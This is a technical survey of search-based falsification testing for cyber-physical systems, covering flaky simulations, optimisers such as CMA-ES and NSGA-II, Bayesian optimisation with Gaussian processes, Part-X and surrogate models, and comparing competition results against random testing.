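Robustness-guided search usually assumes that each test has one score. But according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes can make simulators such as CARLA and Gazebo produce different results from the same random seed, even though the seed should in theory make a run repeat exactly. A test that passes on some runs and fails on others is called flaky.

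Estimates of flakiness vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on what counts as a failure.

Search makes the problem worse because it selects the lowest scores. Suppose 20 scenarios all have a true score of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts each result. The lowest of the 20 results will average about −0.87. This looks like a clear violation, so the search will concentrate on that scenario even though it is no more dangerous than the rest. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this risk for searches that rely on a single simulator.

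Averaging the scores from four runs of each test halves the noise, but 360 simulations then cover only 90 scenarios. The search can save simulations by repeating only the tests that appear to fail and those it is about to build new tests from. Even with five repeats, a scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 17% chance of passing every one.

*Simulator Ensembles* also describes classifiers that predict flakiness from a few runs, and a method that treats a result as more reliable when two simulators agree. This method requires building and running every scenario in both simulators. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, learns readable rules that describe when a system passes or fails, and finds that flaky data barely affect them.

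Some teams discard flaky tests. That is reasonable if the simulator causes the inconsistent results, but a car that brakes too late one time in ten has a real defect, and discarding the test hides it.

### Fewer control points

Using fewer control points gives the search fewer values to find, though it doesn't fix a bad score. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) is based on the observation that simple, coarse signals solve a typical problem either immediately or after small changes. For AT1, one constant value per pedal is enough, so the search could work with two numbers instead of ten.

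The shorter list may not be able to describe the input shape that causes a failure. For example, the throttle pattern targeted with ATheNA in AT51 goes down and up again, which takes at least three control points.

A search can also mix coarse and fine input segments. The algorithm in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search* (2021) tries coarse segments more often, and it matched or beat existing techniques on standard benchmarks. A version that explored entirely at random, without using robustness, did just as well, so the choice of input shapes seems to have mattered more than the score on those benchmarks. The paper proposes the random version as a baseline and calls for benchmarks that better distinguish good methods from bad ones.

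### Optimisers that keep no model

Given a usable score, an optimiser chooses which test to run next. The simplest optimisers do this without predicting the scores of tests they haven't run. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods passive, as opposed to active methods like Bayesian optimisation, which learn how inputs affect the score.

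Simulated annealing works on one test at a time. It changes the current test slightly and simulates the result. If the score is lower, the new test replaces the old one. If it is higher by an amount Δ, the new test still replaces the old one with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as the search goes on. At T = 10, a change that raises the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted, and at T = 1 the chance is 0.7%. The search can therefore climb out of a poor region early on and settles down later. On a plateau Δ is always zero, so it accepts every change and wanders at random. Each step costs one simulation and has to wait for the previous one.

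A genetic algorithm works on a whole group of tests, called the population. With a population of 20, a search for failures in the emergency-braking scenario could run as follows:

1. Draw 20 random scenarios and simulate them.
2. Selection: pick two scenarios at random and make the one with the lower score a parent. Repeat until there are enough parents.
3. Crossover: combine two parents, for example by taking the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's starting distance and walking speed from the other.
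4. Mutation: change some of the numbers slightly.
5. Simulate the 20 new scenarios and return to step 2.

Each round, or generation, uses 20 simulations. The 360 tests that fitted into three hours of CARLA allow 18 generations, the first of which is random. A population of 60 would sample more of the search space at the start but leave only six generations. Elimelech and colleagues note that genetic algorithms can also handle discrete choices, such as the type of road surface, which many other optimisers don't support directly.

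NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm that optimizes several objectives. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the objectives are a small distance to the pedestrian and a large difference from earlier tests. A test with 2 m and 0.8 dominates one with 2.5 m and 0.5. Neither it nor a test with 0.5 m and 0.2 dominates the other, because each is better on one objective. After each generation, NSGA-II pools parents and offspring, keeps the tests that no other test dominates, and fills the remaining places from the next-best group. Within a group, it prefers tests whose objective values are far from those of their neighbours.

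NSGA-II can also avoid masking if each signal has its own objective, because the algorithm never compares one objective with another. With many objectives, however, few tests dominate any others, so selection does little to favor better tests.

Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, compared NSGA-II with an ordinary genetic algorithm and random search on a thermostat, a robot and a lane-keeping car. Both genetic algorithms found clearly worse system behaviour than random search. NSGA-II, which had diversity as its second objective, found failures about as severe as the ordinary algorithm's but more varied. All three methods scored tests on a simplified model, so the comparison doesn't show how many full simulations each would have needed.

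CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) replaces the population with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the inputs. In each generation it draws a batch of tests, ranks them by score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better half, and stretches it in directions that have given better scores. For example, if low scores come from a high throttle combined with a light brake, later draws will tend to combine the two. For n input numbers, the usual batch size is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, so ten numbers need ten simulations per generation. Learning the distribution's shape takes longer, because the covariance matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 55 for ten numbers and 820 for the 40 numbers of the five-car model. Since CMA-ES uses only the ranking, large jumps in the score don't affect it, but on a plateau the ranking is arbitrary.

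Monte Carlo tree search is for problems that consist of choices. It repeats four steps:

1. Selection: follow the most promising choices made so far.
2. Expansion: add a choice that it hasn't tried.
3. Playout: run a trial to see how good that choice is.
4. Backpropagation: pass the result back to every choice that led there.

To decide what is promising, it adds a bonus for neglected options to each option's average reward:

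value = average reward + c × √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of trials so far, n is the number that used this option, and c sets the size of the bonus. ForeSee uses c = 0.2. If one option has an average reward of 0.6 after nine trials and another has 0.4 after a single trial, their values are 0.74 and 0.83, so the next trial goes to the second.

In some tools that use Monte Carlo tree search, the choices in the tree are successive pieces of the input signal. In ForeSee, they are the parts of the formula to score, and each playout runs CMA-ES for up to ten generations with the chosen part. A playout can take about 100 simulations when CMA-ES is searching over ten numbers.

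| Optimiser | Simulations per step | Steps in 360 tests | Tests that can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 1 | 360 | 1 |
| Genetic algorithm or NSGA-II, population 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| CMA-ES, ten numbers | 10 | 36 | 10 |
| Tree search with CMA-ES playouts, as in ForeSee | about 100 | 3 | 10 |

### Guided search against random tests

In the 2026 competition, ATheNA used simulated annealing, and ForeSee used tree search with CMA-ES. ForeSee ran only piecewise-constant signals, so comparing it with random testing is fairest under the fixed rule. The table gives the mean number of simulations in successful runs, with the number of successful runs in brackets where it was below ten.

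| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC2, gap between the last two cars | 12.4 | 83.5 | – (0) |
| CC1, gap between the last two cars | 16.4 | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| AT2, engine speed | 18.8 | 83.4 | 52.4 (7) |
| AT51, first gear | 20.5 | 85.9 | 34.0 |
| NN, levitating magnet | 277.2 | 52.9 | 126.6 |
| AT6c, speed at low engine speed | 326.8 | 228.5 | 149.4 |
| AT6b, speed at low engine speed | 472.2 | 293.6 (9) | 252.4 |
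| PM, pacemaker | 575.8 (6) | 129.7 | – (0) |
| CC4, gap between the last two cars | – (0) | 557.0 (1) | 522.8 (8) |
| AT1, speed | – (0) | – (0) | 472.6 (8) |

Random testing did best on the four easiest requirements, where it needed about 20 simulations or fewer. On requirements where it needed hundreds or never succeeded, at least one guided tool did better. The averages for random testing come from only ten runs and are uncertain by about a third, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

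Results under the free rule follow much the same pattern. ATheNA lost to random testing on AT2, as described earlier, and on AT6a, an easier relative of AT6b, where ATheNA averaged 211.3 simulations and random testing averaged 74.4. The only lower mean on AT6a was 33.8, from fixed-rule runs of CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool. On the pacemaker, ATheNA succeeded in all ten runs with a mean of 129.7 simulations, while random testing succeeded in eight with a mean of 571.8.

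The magnet results show most clearly how much the rarity of failures matters. Under the free rule, random testing needed 38.6 simulations and ATheNA needed 198.3. Under the fixed rule, random testing needed 277.2 and ATheNA needed 52.9. The system, the requirement and ATheNA's hand-written score were the same under both rules, but random tests failed about one-seventh as often under the fixed rule.

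Guided search helps little when failures are common. If 13% of random tests fail, as for AT2 under the free rule, a random first generation of 20 tests contains a failure 94% of the time, so a genetic algorithm usually finds one before it selects any parents. Simulated annealing can do worse than random testing here, because it takes small steps from its starting point and may run many simulations in a region without failures.

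Even when failures are rare, the score has to slope towards them for guided search to beat random testing. On AT1 it does, since more throttle brings the speed steadily closer to the limit, and ForeSee succeeded in eight of ten runs. ATheNA failed in every run, even with a score that rewards high throttle and light braking, so the optimiser matters too. On AT54 under the free rule, where failures are rare and the score has a plateau, ATheNA did worse than random testing.

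A search method can outperform random testing without guidance from a score. On AFC33, a limit on the fuel controller's error, ForeSee found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs, while random testing found none. No score could have guided the first simulation, so the difference must come from the starting point or the shape of the signals.

A genetic algorithm can use the 20 lowest-scoring tests from the random pilot as its starting population. If nearly all the pilot's tests have the same score, the algorithm has no basis for selecting among them, and it makes more sense to change the scoring function or the shape of the inputs before running more simulations.

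## Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of past tests to predict the scores of tests that nobody has run, and picks the next simulation from those predictions. Making the predictions takes computing time but can save simulations, so the method suits systems that are slow to simulate. A typical search runs as follows:

1. Run some initial tests, chosen at random or by a Latin hypercube.
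2. Fit a surrogate model to the scores. A surrogate model is a cheap model, fitted to past simulations, that the program consults in place of some new ones.
3. Rate many possible tests with an acquisition function, a rule that turns the model's predictions into one number per test, and pick the test with the best rating.
4. Simulate that test and compute its robustness.
5. Stop if the robustness is negative. Otherwise add the result to the data and return to step 2.

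Step 3 can rate thousands of tests without running any simulations. The surrogate here predicts only the final score, not how the system behaves over time.

### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untested input a normal distribution of plausible scores. It assumes that similar inputs get similar scores. A function called the kernel measures the similarity, and a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

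k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s² is the variance of the scores before any test, and the length-scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a test reaches. The scores of two tests have a correlation of 0.61 when their inputs are one length-scale apart and 0.01 when they are three apart. With several inputs, each can have its own length-scale.

After some tests with scores y, the predicted score at x has this mean and variance:

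μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ k(x)

The prior mean m is the prediction before any test. K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past tests, k(x) holds those between x and each past test, and I is the identity matrix. ν is the variance of the simulator's noise, which is zero if the same input always gives the same score. The posterior mean moves from m towards the scores of nearby tests. The posterior variance starts at s² and shrinks near past tests, regardless of their scores.

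Suppose a test has one input x between 0 and 1, and two simulations scored 2 at x = 0.2 and 1 at x = 0.8. The prior has mean 1.5, variance 1 and length-scale 0.3, and the scores have no noise. The point x = 0.5 has a kernel value of 0.607 with both simulated points. One simulation scored 0.5 above the prior mean and the other 0.5 below, so they cancel out and the prediction at x = 0.5 is 1.5. The two simulated points have a kernel value of 0.135 with each other, so the variance of the prediction is 1 − 2 × 0.607²/1.135 = 0.35, and its standard deviation is 0.59.

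At x = 1.0, the kernel value is 0.80 with the lower-scoring test and 0.03 with the other. The predicted mean falls to 1.05, and the standard deviation is again 0.59.

### Choosing the next test

An acquisition function has to weigh a low predicted score against high uncertainty. Three common ones are:

failure probability = Φ(−μ/σ)

lower confidence bound = μ − βσ

expected improvement = (f* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (f* − μ)/σ

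Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution, and f* is the lowest score so far. The failure probability is the chance that robustness is below zero. The lower confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of how low the score could be, and β sets how optimistic it is. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new score will fall below f*, where a score above f* counts as zero improvement. The program maximises the failure probability or expected improvement, or minimises the lower confidence bound.

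The next table applies all three to the example, with β = 2 and a third candidate at x = 0.9.

| x | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Failure probability | Expected improvement | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 0.6% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 3.8% | 0.21 | −0.13 |

All three functions pick x = 1.0 from this list, so the program simulates that test next. The lowest predicted mean is at x = 0.9, but that point is so close to the test at 0.8 that its score is unlikely to be much lower than 1. Setting β below about 0.23 would select x = 0.9 instead.

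Suppose the simulation at x = 1.0 returns 0.4. The refitted model then predicts 0.65 at x = 0.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. A failure at x = 0.9 now looks almost impossible, so the program can search elsewhere without simulating that point.

In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025) increase β slowly, from about 0.4 to about 1 over the first 1,000 simulations. They also try Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the Gaussian process and simulates the test where that function is lowest. The random draw replaces β, so there is no such parameter to tune.

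### Where the method weakens

The predictions depend heavily on the length-scale. With the same two scores, changing only ℓ gives very different predictions at x = 1.0:

| Length-scale | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 7.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 3.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.10 | about one in a trillion |

If the length-scale ℓ is too long, the model gives failure almost no probability after just two tests. If ℓ is too short, those tests barely change the model's predictions elsewhere. At ℓ = 0.1, the failure probability at x = 0.5 is 6.7%, which gives the program little basis for preferring either point. Most tools choose the ℓ that makes the observed scores most probable, but when there are only a few scores, several values may fit about equally well.

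More inputs make the problem worse because random tests lie further apart. At a length-scale of 0.3 for every input, two tests separated by the average squared distance between random points have a correlation of 0.40 with one input and about 0.0001 with ten. The model then provides no information about most of the space unless the scores vary slowly enough to justify a much longer length-scale.

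Uncertainty is highest at the edges of the search space, where a point has neighbours on only one side. According to Ramezani and colleagues, standard Bayesian optimisation in many dimensions therefore runs a large share of its simulations there. These simulations are wasted unless the failures are also at the edges.

A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel also models plateaus and jumps poorly. One requirement in the study forbids a particular sequence of gears, and every passing test gets the same score. Standard Bayesian optimisation never found a violation. Versions with local models found one in 25% to 45% of runs, similar to the 30% for the Hybrid Corner-Random baseline, which doesn't use scores.

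The initial tests limit how many simulations a search can save. For AT6b, which fails in about one random test in 251, a search with 100 random initial tests would need about 83 simulations on average to find its first failure, even if its first guided test always failed. On the satellite model, 100 initial tests take almost six days unless they run in parallel.

The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes each fit take about eight times as long.

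### Local surrogates and prior knowledge

Ramezani and colleagues tested two fixes. One of them, TuRBO, fits its Gaussian process only within a box around the best test so far and picks the next tests from the same box. The box doubles in size after a series of improvements and halves when the search stalls. Once the box becomes too small, the program discards it and starts a new one. The local model doesn't have to describe distant regions, and the box keeps the search away from the uncertain edges of the full space.

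πBO lets an engineer say in advance where failures are likely. It multiplies the acquisition function by a prior distribution π(x) raised to the power β*/j, where j is the number of the current iteration and β* is the engineer's confidence. As j grows, the power approaches zero and the prior loses its influence, so a wrong guess does not mislead the search forever.

The study used a prior that favours extreme values, with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on the four quarters of each input's range. Such a prior fades at a rate that depends on the number of inputs. With β* = 10, a value in an outer quarter has a fourfold advantage over one in an inner quarter at iteration 10, and a 15% advantage at iteration 100. If the weights of 40 inputs multiply, a test with all 40 values in outer quarters still has a 256-fold advantage at iteration 100 over a test with all 40 in inner quarters.

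Each method ran 20 times on each requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. The Bayesian methods began with two tests per input number, so 16 tests for eight numbers and 80 for 40. The comparison included Hybrid Corner-Random and the line-search method described earlier. The next table gives average success rates, calculated from the published results for the requirements where the choice of method mattered.

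| Method | 13 requirements that corner-random testing always violated | 11 harder requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 97% | 16% |
| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |
| πBO with a prior for extreme values | 93% | 40% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| Hybrid Corner-Random | 100% | 9% |

The study sorted the requirements by how well corner-random testing did, so the last row partly reflects the sorting. The other rows show a real trade-off, because local models did worse on some of the easy cases but better on many of the hard ones.

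Individual requirements make the reason clearer. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of simulations in successful runs in brackets.

| Requirement | Numbers per test | Standard | TuRBO, lower confidence bound | πBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC2, fixed rule | 40 | 100% (6) | 90% (104) | 100% (30) |
| NN with a wider tolerance, free rule | 12 | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 35% (232) |
| F16 | 3 | 25% (685) | 70% (303) | 60% (350) |
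| AT6b, fixed rule | 40 | 0% | 100% (300) | 0% |
| CC4, fixed rule | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 0% |

The standard method tends to search the edges of the input space. This helps on CC2, which fails at some corners, and on the magnet, which fails where some of the inputs are at their limits, but it ruins the search on AT6b, which needs moderate throttle. In 40 dimensions, πBO did no better than the standard method, which is consistent with its prior fading slowly. In ten dimensions, it recovered from an equally wrong prior. On a requirement that the car's speed stay at or below 85 for ten seconds unless the engine speed reaches 4,500, πBO succeeded in 90% of runs, while the standard method never did.

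The study recommends the lower confidence bound for TuRBO, but the evidence for that choice is weak. Across the 11 hard requirements, the lower confidence bound averaged 80%, against 76% for Thompson sampling and 70% for the failure probability. Nearly all of the difference comes from CC4 under the fixed rule. Without that requirement, every acquisition function compared averages between 76% and 79%.

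CC4 shows a risk of maximising the failure probability. TuRBO never violated CC4 when it maximised the probability of a score below zero, but it succeeded in 60% of runs when it aimed for scores below −1. The failing tests had scores close to −1, so the second target happened to suit the problem. An engineer wouldn't normally know those scores in advance.

These simulation counts don't apply to the competition. Under the fixed rule, the study describes the transmission car's inputs with 40 numbers. Its version of CC4 is also easier to violate because the cars must keep their distance for 20 seconds at a time instead of five. On AT2, TuRBO needed 87 simulations, while the competition's random tests needed about 19.

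### Alternating with CMA-ES

Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, combine Bayesian optimisation with the way CMA-ES narrows its search. The program does not hand over from one method to the other once and for all. It alternates between them:

1. Simulate 20 random tests.
2. Take the five with the lowest scores and compute the mean and standard deviation of each input.
3. Make a new search zone that reaches one standard deviation either side of each mean.
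4. Run 20 tests in this zone, chosen by Bayesian optimisation with the lower confidence bound.
5. Return to step 2, or move to an unexplored region if two zones have brought no improvement.

The zones shrink quickly. Even if the best five tests were spread evenly over a zone, the next zone would be only about 58% as wide in each direction. With five inputs, it would cover about 6% of the previous zone's volume.

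Yancosek and Baheri compared the methods on five systems with four to 11 inputs, repeating each search 150 times. On an automatic-transmission car, the hybrid had a violation rate of 75% with 100 simulations, against 53% for standard Bayesian optimisation. With 500 simulations, the hybrid's rate was still 75%, but the standard method's rose to 86%. On an F-16 model, the hybrid had the higher rate at every budget, for example 90% against 77% with 100 simulations. On an engine's fuel controller, both methods stayed at about 15%.

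CMA-ES alone reached higher rates on four of the five systems, but it had no limit on simulations and used between about 1,200 and 14,400. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do better with the same number of simulations.

The violation rate here is the share of simulations that fail, not the share of runs that find a failure, so a rate of 75% gives little indication of how long it took to find the first one. A method that keeps sampling around its best five tests may also find the same crash many times. The results are most useful to a team that already has a failure and wants more examples like it. According to the paper, the method assumes a smooth score and may not scale to many inputs.

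### Several requirements at once

One simulation can test several requirements, since computing an extra robustness score takes little time. The simplest approach joins the requirements with "and" and minimises the lowest of their scores, but this brings back masking.

In *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos fit a separate Gaussian process to each requirement, using the same simulations for all of them. Their method, minBO, computes the expected improvement for each requirement relative to the lowest score found on any of them, then simulates the test with the highest expected improvement.

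minBO was tested on an F-16 that must avoid the ground, eventually switch off its autopilot, and be in a stable position when it does. The stability scores were much smaller than the altitude scores and masked them. With up to 300 simulations per run, minBO found a violation in all 50 runs, after 16.3 simulations on average. Standard Bayesian optimisation found one in 38 runs, after 24.5 simulations on average. On AT6a, AT6b and AT6c combined, whose scores are similar in size, minBO and standard Bayesian optimisation performed about equally well, with means of 68.7 and 65.8 simulations.

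Using a separate model for each requirement solves only some problems of scale. Each expected improvement is still in the units of its own requirement, so most of the search can go to a requirement whose signal has large values.

ConBO-LS, the Bayesian entry in the competition, also considers a model's requirements together and uses what they have in common. It adds a sampler that picks the requirements most likely to fail, and it drops each requirement once a test violates it. With only one requirement, it becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The table compares its results, as Khandait and colleagues report them, with those of random testing. Each figure is a mean number of simulations, followed in brackets by the number of successful runs if fewer than ten.

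| Requirement | Random, free rule | ConBO-LS, free rule | Random, fixed rule | ConBO-LS, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 18.8 | 13.7 |
| NN | 38.6 | 366.9 | 277.2 | 75.9 |
| AT6a | 74.4 | 187.4 | 156.6 | 304.5 |
| AT6c | 185.2 | 249.0 | 326.8 | 472.1 (9) |
| AT6b | 251.3 | 544.6 (9) | 472.2 | 782.2 (6) |
| PM | 571.8 (8) | 201.0 | 575.8 (6) | 201.0 |
| AT1 | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | 1,131.7 (5) |

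ConBO-LS runs 100 sampled tests before its surrogate starts to guide the search. On AT2 it typically found the failure during those tests, so the AT2 results don't show how well the surrogate works. Much of its apparent success on the magnet under the fixed rule also came from the initial tests. The median was 83 simulations, so at least half of the runs succeeded before the guided search began.

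The surrogate may not be the cause of ConBO-LS's very poor magnet result under the free rule. If its 100 initial tests had failed as often as the random tests did, about 93% of runs would have found a failure within those 100 tests, but the median run needed 236. The most likely explanation is that the two methods used signals of different shapes, which the free rule allows.

On AT6, ConBO-LS was slower on all three requirements under both rules. The initial tests can't explain this, because random initial tests are as good as any other random tests. The guided part of the search therefore seems to have done worse than random testing. One plausible cause is the masking inside each AT6 score, described earlier, which using a separate model for each requirement doesn't remove.

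The comparison is less direct because ConBO-LS shared 1,500 simulations across all ten requirements on the transmission car, while the other tools had 1,500 for each, or up to 15,000 in total. Its count for AT6b therefore includes simulations chosen to test other requirements. A team that has to check all ten may prefer a shared budget. But random tests can also be shared, by checking every simulation against all ten requirements, and this would not change the average number of tests needed to find a violation of each one.

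The mean and median published for CC4 under the fixed rule appear to count failed runs as 1,500 simulations. The report lists one successful run but gives a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500, which would be equal if they covered that run alone. If the AT6b mean under the free rule was calculated the same way, the nine successful runs averaged about 438 simulations instead of 545, which is still more than random testing needed.

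### Part-X

Part-X uses Gaussian processes to estimate how much of the input space violates a requirement, even when no test fails. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe the procedure:

1. Treat the whole input space as one region. Run initial tests in it, then add tests chosen by expected improvement.
2. Use the Gaussian process to estimate a lower limit for the lowest score in the region and an upper limit for the highest.
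3. If the lower limit is above zero, label the region as satisfying the requirement. If the upper limit is below zero, label it as violating.
4. Cut every undecided region in two along a randomly chosen input, and give each half its own model and more tests.
5. Keep testing the labelled regions too, mostly where the model gives failure a higher probability, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
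6. Stop when the budget runs out, or when every region has a label or is too small to cut.

The program then divides the total estimated violating volume by the volume of the whole space. Using many local models also lets it handle scores that jump, as long as the scores vary smoothly within each region.

The guarantees require a deterministic simulator, a closed and bounded input space, and a score that is bounded and, within each region, smooth. The variance and length-scales of each Gaussian process must be known, and the first model must pass cross-validation, which checks its predictions against tests left out of the fit. In practice, the program estimates each model's mean and variance from the data, so the assumption of known values holds only approximately.

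Pedrielli and colleagues tested an F-16 from several starting altitudes, with its initial roll, pitch and yaw as inputs. They ran Part-X 50 times at each altitude, with 5,000 simulations per run.

| Initial altitude | Part-X runs with a failure | Estimated violating share, per million | Upper 95% bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338 ft | 35 of 50 | 4.9 | 12 |
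| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

At 2,300 feet, random sampling gave a failure rate of 679 per million, which agrees well with Part-X's estimate. At 2,338 feet, it gave 2.3 per million. At that rate, 5,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, so Part-X was far better at finding these rare failures.

The result in the last row depends heavily on the model. By the rule of three, even 250,000 independent random tests without a failure would give an upper bound of only 12 per million on the violating share. Part-X's bound is 250 times lower because it relies on the assumption that the score varies smoothly between tests.

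In the competition, Part-X used 20 initial tests and up to 2,000 simulations per run. For AT1, its median was 28.5 simulations under the free rule and 25.5 under the fixed rule, where it succeeded in every run. Part-X has not yet divided the search space after so few simulations, so at least half of the runs amounted to ordinary Bayesian optimisation on one requirement. Those runs needed only a few guided tests to find a failure that 15,000 random tests had missed.

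Its estimates of the violating share were much less reliable. Under the fixed rule, where the signals have the same form, they can be compared with the failure rate of random tests:

| Requirement | Share of random tests that fail | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AT54 | about 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT2 | about 5.3% | 12% to 28% |
| AT6b | about 0.2% | 3.4% to 20% |
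| AT52 | about 1.3% | 0 to 0 |

Part-X found a counterexample to AT52, the requirement for second gear, in all ten runs, but reported a violating share of zero. For CC4 it found no failure and again gave bounds of zero, while ForeSee found violations of CC4 in eight of ten runs. The random rates are uncertain by about a factor of two, too little to explain the gaps for AT2, AT6b and AT52.

The way the bounds were calculated may be part of the reason. In the F-16 experiments, they came from the variation between repeated runs, so they would not widen to reflect an error that every run shares, such as the error from fitting a smooth model to a score with jumps.

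Part-X also has to continue testing after the first failure. At 30 seconds per simulation, 2,000 tests take about 17 hours, and on the satellite model they would take 117 days. With 20 new tests for each undecided region, 2,000 simulations cover at most 100 regions, but splitting each of ten inputs once produces 1,024. Random testing can bound the failure rate without requiring a smooth score. If 2,000 random tests produce no failures, the rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence.

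## Surrogate models of the system under test

The surrogates in Bayesian optimisation are score surrogates, which map a test's inputs to a single number, its robustness. A dynamics surrogate imitates the system itself. It maps the system's current state and inputs to its next state, which includes outputs such as speed and engine speed. The program then computes the robustness from the predicted signals, as it would after a real simulation. Nejati and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on surrogates in testing and found that the surrogates in eight approximated both the system and the requirement check, while those in the other six approximated only the system. They point out that approximating the check adds noise.

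The main advantage of a dynamics surrogate is that it gets far more data from each simulation. A 50-second run of the automatic-transmission car, sampled every 0.01 seconds, gives a score surrogate one data point and a dynamics surrogate 5,000. Even a linear score surrogate for the ten numbers of AT1 has 11 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least 11 simulations. One 24-hour run of the satellite model yields about 2.8 million samples, which Menghi and colleagues found enough to fit a reasonably accurate model. The same fitted model can also be used for every requirement on the system, because only the robustness calculation changes.

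These samples all come from one trajectory, so they are less informative than the same number of samples from separate runs. For example, if the car never leaves second gear during a run, sampling that run more finely gives no information about fourth gear.

### ARIsTEO's loop

ARIsTEO, the tool that Menghi and colleagues built, fits a dynamics surrogate and searches it in place of the real simulator:

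1. Simulate one test on the real simulator and fit a simple model to the recorded signals.
2. Search the fitted model with an ordinary falsification tool until it predicts a failure.
3. Run that test on the real simulator. If it fails there too, return it as a counterexample.
4. If it passes, the predicted failure was spurious. Add the new signals to the data, refit the model and return to step 2.

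After the initial run, each round uses one real simulation, no matter how many tests the program tries on the surrogate model. The 2025 competition limited the program to 1,500 surrogate model runs per round.

The competition version used an ARX model, which predicts the next output from recent outputs and inputs. With one input u and one output y, it is

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−2) + b₂u(t−3),

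where t counts samples. Fitting means choosing the four coefficients that bring the predicted outputs closest to the recorded ones.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which runs the same kind of search directly on the real simulator. On the satellite, a round of ARIsTEO took 18% longer than a round of S-TaLiRo because ARIsTEO refits its surrogate. When they compared the tools on five small models, they therefore gave S-TaLiRo more rounds, ranging from 7 to ARIsTEO's 5 up to 19 to ARIsTEO's 15. They repeated each search 100 times. With the smallest budget, ARIsTEO found a failure in the car transmission model in 85% of runs and S-TaLiRo in 7%. On two smart-home models, neither tool found a failure in more than 13% of runs at any budget. Averaged over all models and budgets, ARIsTEO succeeded in about 48% of runs and S-TaLiRo in about 24%.

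The satellite result is striking but rests on few runs. ARIsTEO found a violation in its first round for all six combinations of requirement and input range, in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo found none in the same time on the four combinations where it was tried. But four hours allow only two or three satellite simulations, and each tool ran twice per combination. Without a count of how often random tests fail, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the surrogate.

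### FReaK and Koopman models

FReaK also alternates between fitting a model and checking its predictions, but it uses a different model and calculates the worst test instead of searching for a failing one.

Its model is linear in transformed variables, an idea from Koopman operator theory. Suppose a system follows these two equations, where a plus sign marks the next time step:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁

x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + x₁²

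The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. If we define a third variable, x₃ = x₁², then x₃⁺ = 0.25x₃ and the second equation becomes x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + x₃. All three equations are linear, and they describe the original system exactly.

Most systems don't allow an exact version. If an input u is added to x₁, the equation for x₃ gains the terms x₁u and u², which are not linear. FReaK therefore settles for an approximation. It uses up to 20 transformed variables, drawn from a family of randomly chosen waves called random Fourier features, and fits the matrices A and B in

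z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bu(k),

where z holds the transformed variables at step k.

Linearity lets the program calculate everything the model can do. Take a toy car model with steps of 2.5 seconds:

speed⁺ = 0.8 × speed + 0.3 × throttle.

From rest, with the throttle anywhere between 0 and 100, the car can reach any speed from 0 to 30 after one step, 0 to 54 after two, and 0 to 124.8 after eight (20 seconds). These ranges are the model's reachable sets. They account for every throttle pattern without the need to simulate any, and they show that the toy model can violate AT1.

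FReaK combines the reachable sets with the requirement and gives a solver the task of finding the trajectory with the lowest robustness. For AT1, the problem can be written as

minimise r, subject to r ≥ 120 − speed(k) − M(1 − d(k)) for every step k.

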